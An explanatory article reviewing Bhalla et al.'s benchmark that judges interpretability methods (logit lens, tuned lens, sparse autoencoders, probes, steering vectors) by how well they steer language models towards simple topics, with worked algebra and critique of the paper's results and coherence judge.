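# Evaluating Interpretability Methods by Intervention: The Steering Benchmark of Bhalla et al. (2024)

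## Reading and steering language models before November 2024

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), a preprint by Usha Bhalla, Suraj Srinivas, Asma Ghandeharioun and Himabindu Lakkaraju, proposes a way to judge methods for explaining what happens inside a large language model. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain in human terms what the numbers inside a trained model represent. Steering means changing those numbers while the model runs to change the text it produces. The preprint proposes judging interpretability methods by how well they can be used for steering. If a method labels one of these numbers "coffee", an experimenter can increase it and check whether the model starts writing about coffee and whether the text still makes sense. Of the four methods tested, two did best on simple topics, though naming the topic in the prompt generally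 worked better.

The first version of the paper is dated 7 November 2024, and the revision, labelled "Preprint", is dated 10 February 2025. Bhalla and Lakkaraju are at Harvard, and Ghandeharioun is at Google DeepMind. Srinivas listed Harvard as an affiliation in the first version, but a later summary by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute lists Bosch AI. The code and test prompts are public.

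### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer revises in turn. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 48 layers, uses 1,600 numbers per token and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

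Layers revise the vector by adding to it. If x is the activation that enters layer ℓ, and F is whatever that layer computes, then

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + F(x(ℓ)).

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer takes the current sum as input, so if an experimenter adds a vector to it, every later layer computes with the altered sum. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final activation into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities.

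When a language model processes the prompt "Before work I always make myself a cup of", something in its activation at the last word must make "coffee" a likely continuation. Much interpretability work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept such as coffee corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that the amount of "coffee" in an activation is roughly how far it extends along that direction. The hypothesis does not include a method for finding the direction, and by 2024 there were several.

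### Finding "coffee" in an activation

The logit lens takes the least compute of these methods. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 to let people watch a prediction take shape. It applies the unembedding matrix directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. On GPT-2, the guesses converge fairly steadily on the model's final prediction, so with the coffee prompt one might see vague guesses early on, then "tea", then "coffee". The method needs no training data, and each of its features is a vocabulary token.

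The logit lens works less well on other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. This happens because different layers can represent the same thing differently. According to the documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software, representations may rotate, shift or stretch from one layer to the next.

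The tuned lens corrects for this. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues train a matrix A and an offset b, and apply the logit lens to Ax + b instead of x. Training brings the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned-lens score for "coffee" at layer 12 is therefore an estimate, from that layer, of the probability the model will finally give that word. Because both lenses interpret a layer through the model's next-word predictions, they won't necessarily reveal information about coffee that has no bearing on the next word.

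A linear probe starts from a chosen concept. Researchers built probes to find out whether a model's activations carry some piece of information, such as a word's part of speech. To build a probe for coffee, a researcher labels activations from texts about coffee and from other texts, then fits a linear classifier that gives the probability that an activation belongs to the coffee group. But texts about coffee also tend to mention mornings and cafés, and the classifier may rely on those instead. Belrose and colleagues note that probes can come to depend on features unrelated to the model's performance.

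With a sparse autoencoder (SAE) nobody names the concept in advance. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a network of two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation x into a very long list of feature values z, most of them zero. The second, the decoder, assigns each feature i a direction dᵢ and adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their values, to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

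‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes the network to describe each activation with few features, and λ sets the balance. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any token. All three SAEs recovered at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

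SAE features are unlabeled at first. A person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label such as "references to coffee". The label is a guess about what activates the feature, and turning the feature up may not make the model write about coffee.

Steering vectors were developed to change a model's behaviour, whether or not they also explained it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, ran each of a set of multiple-choice questions through the model twice, once ending in the answer that shows a behaviour and once in the answer that shows its opposite. They averaged the difference between the two activations over all the questions, then added that average, scaled by a chosen multiplier, at every token position after the user's prompt. The equivalent vector for coffee is the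 mean activation on texts about coffee minus the mean on texts about other things.

The method works to a limited extent. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector raised the average probability of the answer showing "corrigibility" (here, willingness to accept changes to oneself) from 0.57 to 0.83. A system prompt asking for the same behaviour reached 0.79, and the two together reached 0.93. The vector alone scored higher than the prompt alone on four of the seven behaviours and lower on three, including sycophancy, where adding the vector slightly lowered the score. Larger multipliers made the text visibly worse, so the researchers restricted the range. The method also doesn't explain what a steering vector contains, beyond the fact that it separates one set of texts from another.

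### Why readings and edits did not line up

Bhalla and colleagues give three reasons why interpretability and control had remained separate. One is that different methods gave explanations on different scales. For a single activation, the logit lens might give a score of 14 for the token "coffee", a probe a probability of 0.9, and an SAE a value of 3 for a feature labelled "references to coffee". These numbers cannot be converted to a common scale, and if they disagree, examining them more closely will not show which to believe.

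There was also no standard test of steering, as the best-known demonstration shows. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and in May 2024 Anthropic turned it up and put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would advise a user with $10 to spend to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The developer Simon Willison asked it for pet pelican names and got "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion, as he reported in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*. Anthropic took its ability to find and alter such features as a sign that it was beginning to understand how language models work.

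That conclusion is reasonable for one feature. Templeton and colleagues set two conditions for accepting a label: the concept should be present whenever the feature is active, and changing the feature should change behaviour in a way that matches the concept. To test the first, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand activations against a rubric. They tested the second with steering experiments that Anthropic later described as qualitative. The bridge example did not show how the millions of other features would behave, or whether a plain instruction to keep mentioning the bridge would have worked just as well.

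Anthropic followed up with measurements thirteen days before Bhalla and colleagues posted their first version. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports tests of 29 features related to social bias and politics. Steering within a moderate range of strengths left the model's general knowledge mostly intact, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. The effects often differed from what the features' labels suggested. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted answers about immigration by about 22%, while a feature about immigration shifted them by about 4%. The study covered only one method on one model, and its tests were multiple-choice questions, so it could not show whether SAEs steered better or worse than the alternatives.

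Anthropic explained that its researchers had picked features by the contexts in which they are active, and that these contexts need not match a feature's effect on the output. The third reason that Bhalla and colleagues give is similar. They call it the "predict/control discrepancy", a term from Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. Wattenberg and Viégas cite four earlier reports in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best vector for steering it. A probe that relies on a spurious correlation would produce this difference. They also sketch how it could happen when the probe has found something real.

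Their example concerns toxic text, but it runs the same way for coffee. Let v be the direction for "this token is about coffee". Suppose some layer does nothing except copy information from the previous token into the current one, and to keep the two apart it first rotates the copy with a matrix A:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + A xᵢ₋₁.

After this layer, "coffee" has two directions: v for the current token and Av for the one before. Suppose a probe is trained on the last token of each prompt. If that token is usually a neutral word like "of", the probe may learn only Av and still detect coffee accurately. But subtracting Av from every activation may not stop the model from writing about coffee, because the choice of next word may depend mostly on v. An effective edit would subtract c₁v + c₂Av, and finding the two weights takes experiments on the output. Wattenberg and Viégas call the analysis speculative,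 and it describes an idealised layer, but it shows that a correctly trained probe can detect a concept accurately and still give a poor direction for steering.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which Ghandeharioun coauthored, gave the most careful evidence of a gap between locating a fact in a model and changing it. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall, and located each one by causal tracing. This technique corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers bring the answer back. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Hase and colleagues then overwrote each fact by editing the weights of a single layer, and tested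 whether edits succeeded more often at the layers where tracing had located the fact.

Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work better at the layers where tracing located a fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. This may be partly because the main editing method succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer they tried except the last, which left little for tracing to explain. But they repeated the analysis with other editing methods and with several variants of the task, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it, and tracing never explained more than about 3% of additional variance. They suggest that many layers could hold a given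 fact and that an edit at one can override what the others contribute. The experiment changed weights, whereas steering changes activations, so it is a reason for caution about steering but not a direct test of it.

### Intervention as a goal, and the case against

Bhalla and colleagues responded by arguing that intervention is a fundamental goal of interpretability. Their thesis contains two claims, one about correctness and one about usefulness. The introduction to the first version mentions only correctness, and the revised introduction adds usefulness, although the body of the paper covered both from the start.

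The claim about correctness is that an explanation implies a prediction an experimenter can check. If a feature encodes references to Paris, then raising it should produce more of them. Belrose and colleagues had already argued that a change which doubles the tuned lens's probability for "dog" should affect the model's own output in a similar way, and had tested their lens on that basis. Bhalla and colleagues added a proposal to put competing methods through one common test. A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the label may be wrong, or it may be right but the edit so crude that later layers receive an activation unlike any that occurred in training.

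The claim about usefulness is that a method is valuable if it lets people change what models do in ways they want, for instance to reduce bias or improve safety. For this claim, the quality of the steered text matters. Either claim can be true of a method without the other. The Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to have had the right label, but at the strength Anthropic chose, the steered model didn't give useful advice on how to spend $10. Prompts and steering vectors can be very useful without explaining anything.

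Understanding a model can be useful even without the ability to control it. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to detect prompt injection, meaning text planted in a model's input to hijack its instructions, often with near-perfect accuracy and without steering the model. A coffee probe that has settled on Av would likewise be a good coffee detector. Hase and colleagues similarly argue that their own negative result does not invalidate what causal tracing shows about where a model carries information, because where to intervene is a separate question. If so, editing experiments may not be able to confirm claims about location either.

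Bhalla et al. have a decent reply to this objection. They call intervention *a* fundamental goal, which leaves room for others. Many researchers in the field also justify their work by the prospect of control, and Bhalla et al. blame the missing link between explanation and intervention for illusory results in earlier work. Most importantly, the claim that a model *uses* a feature to produce its text is causal, and passive observation is weak evidence for it, as the probe that learned about mornings and cafés shows. The reply answers the objection for causal claims, but not for someone who only wants an alarm that goes off at the right time, because a steering test doesn't measure that.

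## Four interpretability methods written as encoders and decoders

Bhalla and colleagues write each method as a pair of maps so that they can test methods with such different scales in the same way. An encoder f turns an activation into feature values that a person can read, and a decoder g turns feature values back into an activation. Steering means changing the feature values before decoding them. In the paper's example, a model normally continues "My favorite color is" with "blue". When the experimenter encodes an activation from a middle layer, raises the value for "red" and decodes the result, the model continues with "red" instead.

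### The equations and the dictionaries

Three equations describe the whole procedure:

z = f(x) = σ(xD)

x̂ = g(z) = zD⁻¹

x̂′ = g(Edit(z))

The activation x is a row of d numbers. The dictionary D is a matrix with one column per feature, so xD gives one value per feature. The function σ acts on each value separately, and for the two lenses it leaves the values unchanged. Decoding the unedited values gives the reconstruction x̂, and decoding the edited values gives x̂′. Inside the model, x̂′ replaces x, which affects every token that follows.

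The symbol D⁻¹ is a little misleading, because only a square matrix can have an ordinary inverse and none of these dictionaries is square. Only SAEs come with a decoder, so Bhalla and colleagues had to design one for each of the other three methods.

| Method | D | D⁻¹ | Edit used in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | unembedding matrix | its low-rank pseudoinverse | zᵢ′ = α·max(z), then decode |
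| Tuned lens | learned correction A times the unembedding matrix | pseudoinverse of that product | zᵢ′ = α·max(z), then decode |
| SAE | encoder weights | decoder weights | zᵢ′ = α·max(z), then decode |
| Linear probe | [θ, I] | θᵀ stacked on I − θθᵀ | x + αθ |
| Steering vector | none | none | x + αv |

The equations omit some details of SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) write the encoder as σ(xW + b) and the decoder as zW′ + b′, with separate weights and offsets that are trained together. The SAEs for GPT2-small use a σ that sets negative values to zero, while those for Gemma2-2b set all values below a learned threshold to zero. Jørgensen and Hansen also warn that the encoder weights that detect a feature may not represent it cleanly, and they take the decoder's direction as the feature instead. An SAE can therefore use different directions to read and write the same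 concept.

The unembedding matrix has far more columns than rows because the vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has numbers. Its pseudoinverse takes any list of token scores and returns the activation whose scores are closest to that list, measured by the sum of squared differences. If the scores came from a real activation, an exact pseudoinverse normally returns that activation. A low-rank pseudoinverse ignores activation directions that barely affect the token scores, because recovering them would require dividing by very small numbers, which magnifies noise. For the tuned lens, the decoder must also undo the correction A.

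A probe gives a single score, xθ, where θ is the vector of its weights, and one number is not enough to rebuild an activation. The paper's table gets round this by carrying the activation along. With D = [θ, I], where I is the identity matrix, z contains the probe's score followed by a complete copy of x. The decoder then computes

x̂ = (xθ)θᵀ + x(I − θθᵀ) = x.

The terms in θ cancel whatever its length, so the reconstruction is always exact, which is no great achievement when x was in z all along. The length of θ matters only once somebody edits the score. If an experimenter sets it to c and decodes, the probe's score on the new activation is

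xθ + (c − xθ)‖θ‖²,

which equals c for every activation only if θ has length 1. (All this concerns the score before the probe converts it into a probability.)

In the experiments in both versions, Bhalla and colleagues add αθ directly to the activation instead of using this decoder. They do the same with αv for a steering vector v, which has no encoder. In the text of the first version, they gave the probe's inverse as x + θ, and in the revision they say that a probe does not strictly need an inverse.

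The unification is therefore partial, because the equations describe how the lenses and SAEs change an activation, while probes and steering vectors bypass the decoder. This affects the comparison in two ways. First, adding αθ raises the probe's score by the same amount on every token, whereas the rule for the other methods sets a feature to a chosen level regardless of its original level. Second, an edit that goes through a decoder replaces the entire activation, so anything the decoder fails to rebuild is lost.

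### What the edit does to a small example

For the lenses and SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues set the chosen feature to α times the largest value in z. They avoid a fixed constant because it could have drastically different effects on different tokens and prompts. They say that an α above 1 makes the feature "the most dominant feature in the latent vector". This is true of z′ if the largest value is positive, but not necessarily of the decoder's output activation.

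A model with two numbers per activation and three tokens is enough to show this. Let the tokens be "tea", "coffee" and "cup", with the unembedding matrix

D = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1]].

The activation x = (2, 1) has the scores z = (2, 1, 3), so "cup" leads. To steer towards "coffee" with α = 2, the experimenter sets its score to 2 × 3 = 6, which gives z′ = (2, 6, 3). But no activation in this model has those scores. The third column of D is the sum of the other two, so the score for "cup" must equal "tea" plus "coffee", and 2 + 6 is not 3. The pseudoinverse returns the nearest activation that does exist:

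x̂′ = (1/3, 13/3).

Encoding this again gives (1/3, 13/3, 14/3). "Coffee" has risen from 1 to about 4.3, but "cup" has also risen, to about 4.7, and is still the largest. The edit has moved the activation by 5/3 of its original length. "Coffee" becomes the largest only if α exceeds 7/3.

### Why the logit lens needed such large strengths

A general version of this calculation follows from the properties of the pseudoinverse, though Bhalla and colleagues do not give one. If the experimenter raises the score of token i by δ, decoding and re-encoding multiplies the list of scores by the matrix D⁻¹D, so the token's score ends up higher by only δpᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of that matrix. With an exact pseudoinverse and an unembedding matrix of full rank, D⁻¹D is an orthogonal projection onto a d-dimensional space, so its diagonal entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d. With V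 tokens in the vocabulary, the average pᵢ is therefore d/V.

In the small example, d/V is 2/3, and each of the three tokens has exactly that value. The experimenter asked for an increase of 5 in "coffee" and got 10/3.

Real models keep much less. GPT2-small has 768 numbers per activation (*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, 2022) and the usual GPT-2 vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so V/d is about 65. For Gemma2-2b, *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) gives 2,304 numbers and 256,128 tokens, so V/d is about 111. Multiplying those two figures gives the 590,118,912 embedding parameters listed in the model's report, *Gemma 2* (2024). Llama2-7b has 4,096 numbers and 32,000 tokens, so V/d is about 8.

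These ratios are close to the strengths (α) that Bhalla and colleagues used with the logit lens, which ranged from 50 to 130 on GPT2-small, from 100 to 230 on Gemma2-2b and from 0.5 to 19 on Llama2-7b. Most of a setting as high as 100 probably compensates for what the decoder discards, since the rule is supposed to make a feature dominant as soon as α passes 1.

The ratio is only an order of magnitude, not a threshold, because it is an average and individual tokens can lie well above or below it. Other tokens also move, as "cup" did, and "Coffee" would presumably rise along with "coffee". A low-rank pseudoinverse keeps even less of the edit than an exact one. The tuned lens fits the pattern less well. Its correction A cancels out of the calculation if A is invertible, so the ratio should be the same, but the strengths on GPT2-small ran only from 20 to 40.

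### The direction of a logit-lens edit

The same algebra shows what the logit lens adds to an activation. Write uᵢ for the column of D that belongs to token i. With an exact pseudoinverse,

x̂′ = x + δ uᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹.

The added vector is the token's unembedding direction, rescaled so that directions shared by many tokens count for less. A logit-lens edit is therefore a kind of steering vector, built from the model's output weights without any example texts. It always raises the target token's score at the layer being edited.

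Unless later layers cancel this push, part of it can reach the final unembedding matrix even if none of those layers responds to "coffee" as a concept. This is an advantage when the test is whether the output contains the word "coffee".

Later work on other steering vectors supports the mechanism. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a logit-lens measurement predicts which concepts can be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The paper's explanation is that a steering direction must put high weight on the target token when projected through the unembedding matrix. A logit-lens edit does this by construction.

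### Comparing strengths across methods

The values of α differ so much between methods that comparing them directly would be meaningless. Bhalla and colleagues tested these ranges:

| Model (layer edited) | Logit lens | Tuned lens | SAE | Steering vector | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small (9) | 50–130 | 20–40 | 3–6 | 2–10 | 150–350 |
| Llama2-7b (18) | 0.5–19 | 1–23 | not given | 0.5–6 | 10–150 |
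| Gemma2-2b (20) | 100–230 | not given | 1–5 | 3–6 | 200–350 |

SAEs follow the same rule as the logit lens but need far smaller values. An SAE's decoder adds up feature directions, so an increase in one feature reaches the activation in full, with no projection to shrink it. Probes also need large values, but because their weight vectors are short. In the paper's sample outputs for "yoga" at the highest strengths on Gemma2-2b, a probe with α = 350 moves the activation about as far as a steering vector with α = 6, so the probe's vector must have been roughly 70 times shorter.

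To put the methods on one scale, Bhalla and colleagues use the normalised edit distance,

‖x̂′ − x‖ / ‖x‖,

which is the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation. A value of 0.5 means that the edit moved the activation by half its own length. This is a much better basis for comparison than α. Even within one method, holding α constant across the layers of GPT2-small did not hold the distance constant.

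The distance does not capture the direction of the edit, and two edits of equal length can have very different effects on the text. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that an edited activation may be unlike those the model normally produces. They think such edits may still be principled, because the residual stream is additive and concepts seem to correspond to directions. That is a fair reason to expect small edits to work, but a weaker reason to expect the same of an edit as large as the activation itself, since the linear representation hypothesis does not specify how far an activation can safely be moved along a direction.

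### What the decoder loses

For methods that use a decoder, the distance also includes reconstruction error, because replacing x with x̂ changes the activation if the two differ before any feature is edited. Bhalla and colleagues measured this error as ‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖. For the logit lens it was 0.52 on Gemma2-2b, 0.00005 on Llama2-7b and 0.22 on GPT2-small. For the tuned lens it was 0.005 on Llama2-7b and 0.32 on GPT2-small, and for SAEs it was 0.38 on Gemma2-2b and 1.64 on GPT2-small. They give no figures for Llama3-8b, which they added in the revision.

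On Llama2-7b, the logit lens behaves as an exact pseudoinverse should. On Gemma2-2b, its error of 0.52 means that much of the activation is missing, perhaps because a low-rank pseudoinverse drops some directions. This error also makes the edit distances for that model harder to interpret. In the paper's examples for "yoga", logit-lens edits on Gemma2-2b have distances of 0.6 and 0.7, but much of that change may come from the error rather than from the edit itself.

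The SAE reconstruction error for GPT2-small is stranger. At 1.64, it is higher than the error of exactly 1 that a decoder would get by returning all zeros. A mismatch in how the activations were scaled could produce such a number, but the paper does not explain it.

There is a standard way to keep reconstruction error out of a steering experiment. Templeton and colleagues used it for their steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Jørgensen and Hansen set it out in three steps. Compute what the SAE fails to rebuild, e = x − x̂. Set the chosen feature to a value c and decode. Then add e back to the result. Because the decoder is linear, this comes to

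x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction. Everything in the activation except the amount of dᵢ stays as it was, and setting the feature to the value it already had returns x exactly. Bhalla and colleagues leave out the last step, so their edited activation is

x − e + (α·max(z) − zᵢ)dᵢ.

Bhalla et al. deliberately leave out the error e, and describe x̂′ as reflecting the explanation method's error as well as the edit. If an SAE is supposed to explain an activation, adding back the part it could not explain makes the test easier to pass, because that part helps the model keep working. But leaving it out means that an edit could also fail because of poor reconstruction. For steering, which doesn't require a complete explanation, discarding e is a handicap with no benefit.

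Leaving out the error term handicaps other methods as well as SAEs. On Gemma2-2b, the logit lens lost more of the activation than the SAE did, so the missing error term is unlikely to explain why SAEs steered less well there. On GPT2-small, the SAE's error was more than seven times the logit lens's, so the missing term may explain much of the SAE's weaker steering.

Bhalla and colleagues checked whether reconstruction alone damaged the text. They replaced x with x̂, left every feature untouched, and had a language model score the output for coherence. Their public code, AI4LIFE-GROUP's *interp_interv*, has an option for this check. The scores generally matched those of the unmodified models. This is surprising for GPT2-small, given its error of 1.64, but it could happen if the SAE's output pointed in roughly the right direction and was only too long. GPT-2 normalises each activation before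 a layer processes it, which removes most differences in length. If so, much of an edit distance above 1.64 on that model could have little effect on the text.

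## The steering benchmark and its results

Bhalla and colleagues tested the methods on 210 open-ended prompts about poetry, travel, nature, journaling, science, the arts and other subjects. Examples include "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished" and "What is your favorite dad joke?" A prompt with one right answer would make a poor test. For example, if a model is asked for the integral of sin(3x)cos(y) after a "unicorn" edit, it is arguably working properly when it leaves unicorns out. A haiku can be about anything, so if unicorns are missing from one, the method is more likely to be at fault.

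### Topics, models and gaps

The ten topics are beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. For each prompt, the steered model writes 30 tokens, and the edit counts as a success if the topic word or phrase appears in them. Bhalla and colleagues chose simple topics because a word is much easier to detect than an abstract trait like sycophancy. The pretrained SAEs also had features for these topics, the logit lens's vocabulary contains the words, and labelled example sentences are easy to collect.

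Bhalla et al. steered GPT2-small (released in 2019), Llama2-7b (2023) and Gemma2-2b (2024). The revision added Llama3-8b (2024), the largest of the four at 8 billion parameters. The scores show how the methods compared on these small models, but they are little evidence of how well anyone could steer a model from late 2026.

To train the probes and steering vectors, Bhalla and colleagues collected 200 pairs of sentences for each topic, with one sentence in each pair about the topic and the other about something similar. For "pink", for example, they asked ChatGPT for sentences containing the word and then for sentences about other colours. They add in the revision that they wrote the first examples by hand and checked all the data. To compute a steering vector, they averaged over every token of each sentence, because a mention of pink can come anywhere in it. They found this worked much better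 than using only the last token.

For the SAEs, Bhalla et al. searched Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features with machine-written labels, and picked the feature whose label best matched each topic. Some topics had no exact match. The SAE for GPT2-small had no feature for football or yoga. On Gemma2-2b, the football feature also covered baseball, and the closest feature to yoga was labeled "instructions related to yoga poses and their benefits". In such cases they dropped the topic or used the nearest feature, and they report that many imperfect features still worked reasonably well.

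There are no tuned-lens results for Gemma2-2b and no SAE results for Llama2-7b, so only GPT2-small and Llama3-8b were tested with all four interpretability methods. On GPT2-small, the SAE had the very large reconstruction error described earlier. The revision adds ReFT-r1, a set of features that other researchers had trained on labelled data, but only for layer 20 of Gemma2-2b.

### Success at a given edit distance

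Success rose with edit size and then levelled off. At a given edit distance, the two lenses generally succeeded most often, except on Gemma2-2b, where ReFT-r1 did better. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits to succeed reasonably often. Bhalla and colleagues originally reported that probes and steering vectors had hardly any effect on Gemma2-2b, even at higher strengths. In the revision, they say that success improved with strength for all methods and models.

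They also measured the probability that the steered model assigned to words related to the topic, which can rise even if the word never appears. Every method raised it on every model. For SAEs it was around 10⁻⁵, and for the other methods it ranged from 10⁻⁴ to 0.5 (taking the paper's "10e−5" to mean 10⁻⁵). The SAE figure can't be the typical probability of the topic word throughout the text. A word with a probability of 10⁻⁵ at each of 30 positions would appear in about one output in 3,000, yet they call the SAEs "moderately successful".

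### What steering did to the text

Llama3.1-8b scored the coherence of each output from 1 to 10. In the first version of the paper, Bhalla and colleagues quote their instruction to the model, which was to score "just grammar and comprehension, ignoring incomplete sentences". In the revision, they define coherence more broadly, as grammatical correctness, consistency and relevance to the prompt.

The lenses lost the most coherence per unit of edit distance, and even their smallest edits noticeably damaged the text. But a small lens edit also got the topic into the text more often than an equally small edit by another method. A user would care about how much coherence remains at a given success rate, and the lenses did best among the interpretability methods on this measure. In settings where coherence stayed within one point of the unedited model's average, their success rates were about 0.5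 and 0.6.

It isn't clear what those two numbers refer to. In the first version, Bhalla and colleagues say that the lenses have good trade-offs "for GPT2-small and LLama2-7b", with success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 "respectively", so the numbers belong to the two models. The revised sentence mentions no models, so "respectively" now matches 0.5 to the logit lens and 0.6 to the tuned lens. The cutoff is also unclear, because the main text describes a band of one point around the clean average, while the captions describe the same band as one standard deviation. On any reading, the best interpretability methods missed an easy target 40% to 50% of the time when the output had to stay close to its normal quality.

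Prompting, in which the researchers told the model to talk about the topic, did better than all of them on this trade-off. Success fell somewhat short of 100% because the outputs were only 30 tokens long, and approached 100% with longer outputs. The researchers could not use prompting on GPT2-small, which has no training in following instructions, and in the first version of the paper they report that it worked less well on Gemma2-2b for the same reason. The notes to AI4LIFE-GROUP's code recommend tuning the prompt template, which is fixed in the script, so a more careful prompt might have widened the lead.

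The sample outputs for "yoga" show the damage more clearly than the averages do. The scores in brackets are edit distance and coherence.

| Method and model | At a good strength | At the highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, Gemma2-2b | "really excited about the yoga retreats" (0.6; 7) | "Yoga Yoga Yoga Yoga" (0.7; 3) |
| Tuned lens, Llama2-7b | "I'm not a gym rat, but I'm a yoga instructor" (0.4; 4) | "Yoga" followed by "ogaogaoga" (0.5; 2) |
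| ReFT-r1, Gemma2-2b | a start-up idea for a "virtual yoga studio" (0.3; 8) | "in the midst of the trees", repeated (0.5; 5) |
| SAE, Gemma2-2b | "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree" (0.9; 6) | "a sequence that is a sequence" (1.2; 5) |
| Steering vector, Gemma2-2b | "I have been practicing yoga for 7 years" (0.6; 5) | "initially initially initially" (1.3; 5) |
| Linear probe, Gemma2-2b | "maybe you were sitting in a yoga studio" (0.7; 5) | "the one and only, the one and only" (1.1; 4) |

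All the methods eventually produce repetitive text, but only the lenses repeat the word "yoga". Their "Yoga Yoga Yoga Yoga" passes a test for that word, while another method's "initially initially initially" fails it. A lens can therefore keep scoring successes after its text has become useless, which is a good reason to look at success and coherence together.

### How good was the judge?

The yoga samples also raise a doubt about the coherence scores. The steering vector's readable sentences about practising yoga got a 5, and so did its output that collapsed into "initially". The tuned lens's gym sentence scored 5 in the first version and 4 in the revision, although the text is identical. These are single outputs, though, and a judge that is noisy on individual texts can still be accurate on average.

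To check the judge's scores, Bhalla and colleagues compared them with blind human ratings of 100 outputs from each model, and with error counts from LanguageTool, a grammar checker with thousands of rules. Both correlations (r) were strong, and the one with LanguageTool was negative because it counts mistakes. They also reported r², which should be the square of r.

| Steered model | Judge and humans: r | r squared | Printed r² | Judge and grammar checker: r | r squared | Printed r² |
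|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.75 | −0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gemma2-2b | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.78 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| GPT2-small | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.86 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Rounding cannot explain the difference in five of the eight cases, including all four comparisons with humans. The two columns may come from different calculations, or one may contain mistakes. The paper also calls the judge Llama3.1-8b in most of the text but Llama3-8b in the account of this check. If the judge was Llama3-8b, it was also one of the steered models.

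Taken at face value, correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 are high enough to suggest that the judge can separate fluent text from incoherent text, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect differences of a single point. If the 100 outputs ranged from normal sentences to endless repetition, the judge could agree with people about the extremes and still be unreliable near the cutoff used to calculate the headline success rates. The large gaps between methods are therefore more reliable than the exact values of 0.5 and 0.6.

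The researchers also tried perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Fluent text usually has low perplexity, but so does repetitive text. After twenty copies of "coffee", a model assigns a high probability to another, so the output scores well despite its poor quality. The perplexity results disagreed with the coherence scores, and Bhalla and colleagues disregarded the perplexity results.

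### Why the lenses did well

Bhalla and colleagues think that SAEs did worse mainly because their labels are often wrong. They say that a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes represents "beans" and "coffee beans", so raising it only sometimes produces more mentions of coffee. This is plausible, but an output about coffee beans contains the word "coffee" and would pass the test, so the example only explains failures where the model writes about beans alone. The quoted label also differs from both coffee labels listed in the first version of the paper, which are "references to coffee-related words" on GPT2-small and "references to coffee and related cafés or establishments" on Gemma2-2b. Bhalla and colleagues did not test their explanation by correcting the labels and measuring steering again.

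Bhalla et al. attribute the weakness of probes and steering vectors to spurious correlations in the training sentences. Every probe classified its test sentences with 100% accuracy, on every topic and every model, so the probes could detect the topic, at least in sentences like those in the training set. But this accuracy doesn't show what they relied on. In a small set of simple sentences, many directions could separate the two groups perfectly, and only some of them would be useful for steering. Spurious correlations would fit the results, but so would a possibility that Wattenberg and Viégas raised, that a probe can find something real and still give a poor direction for steering.

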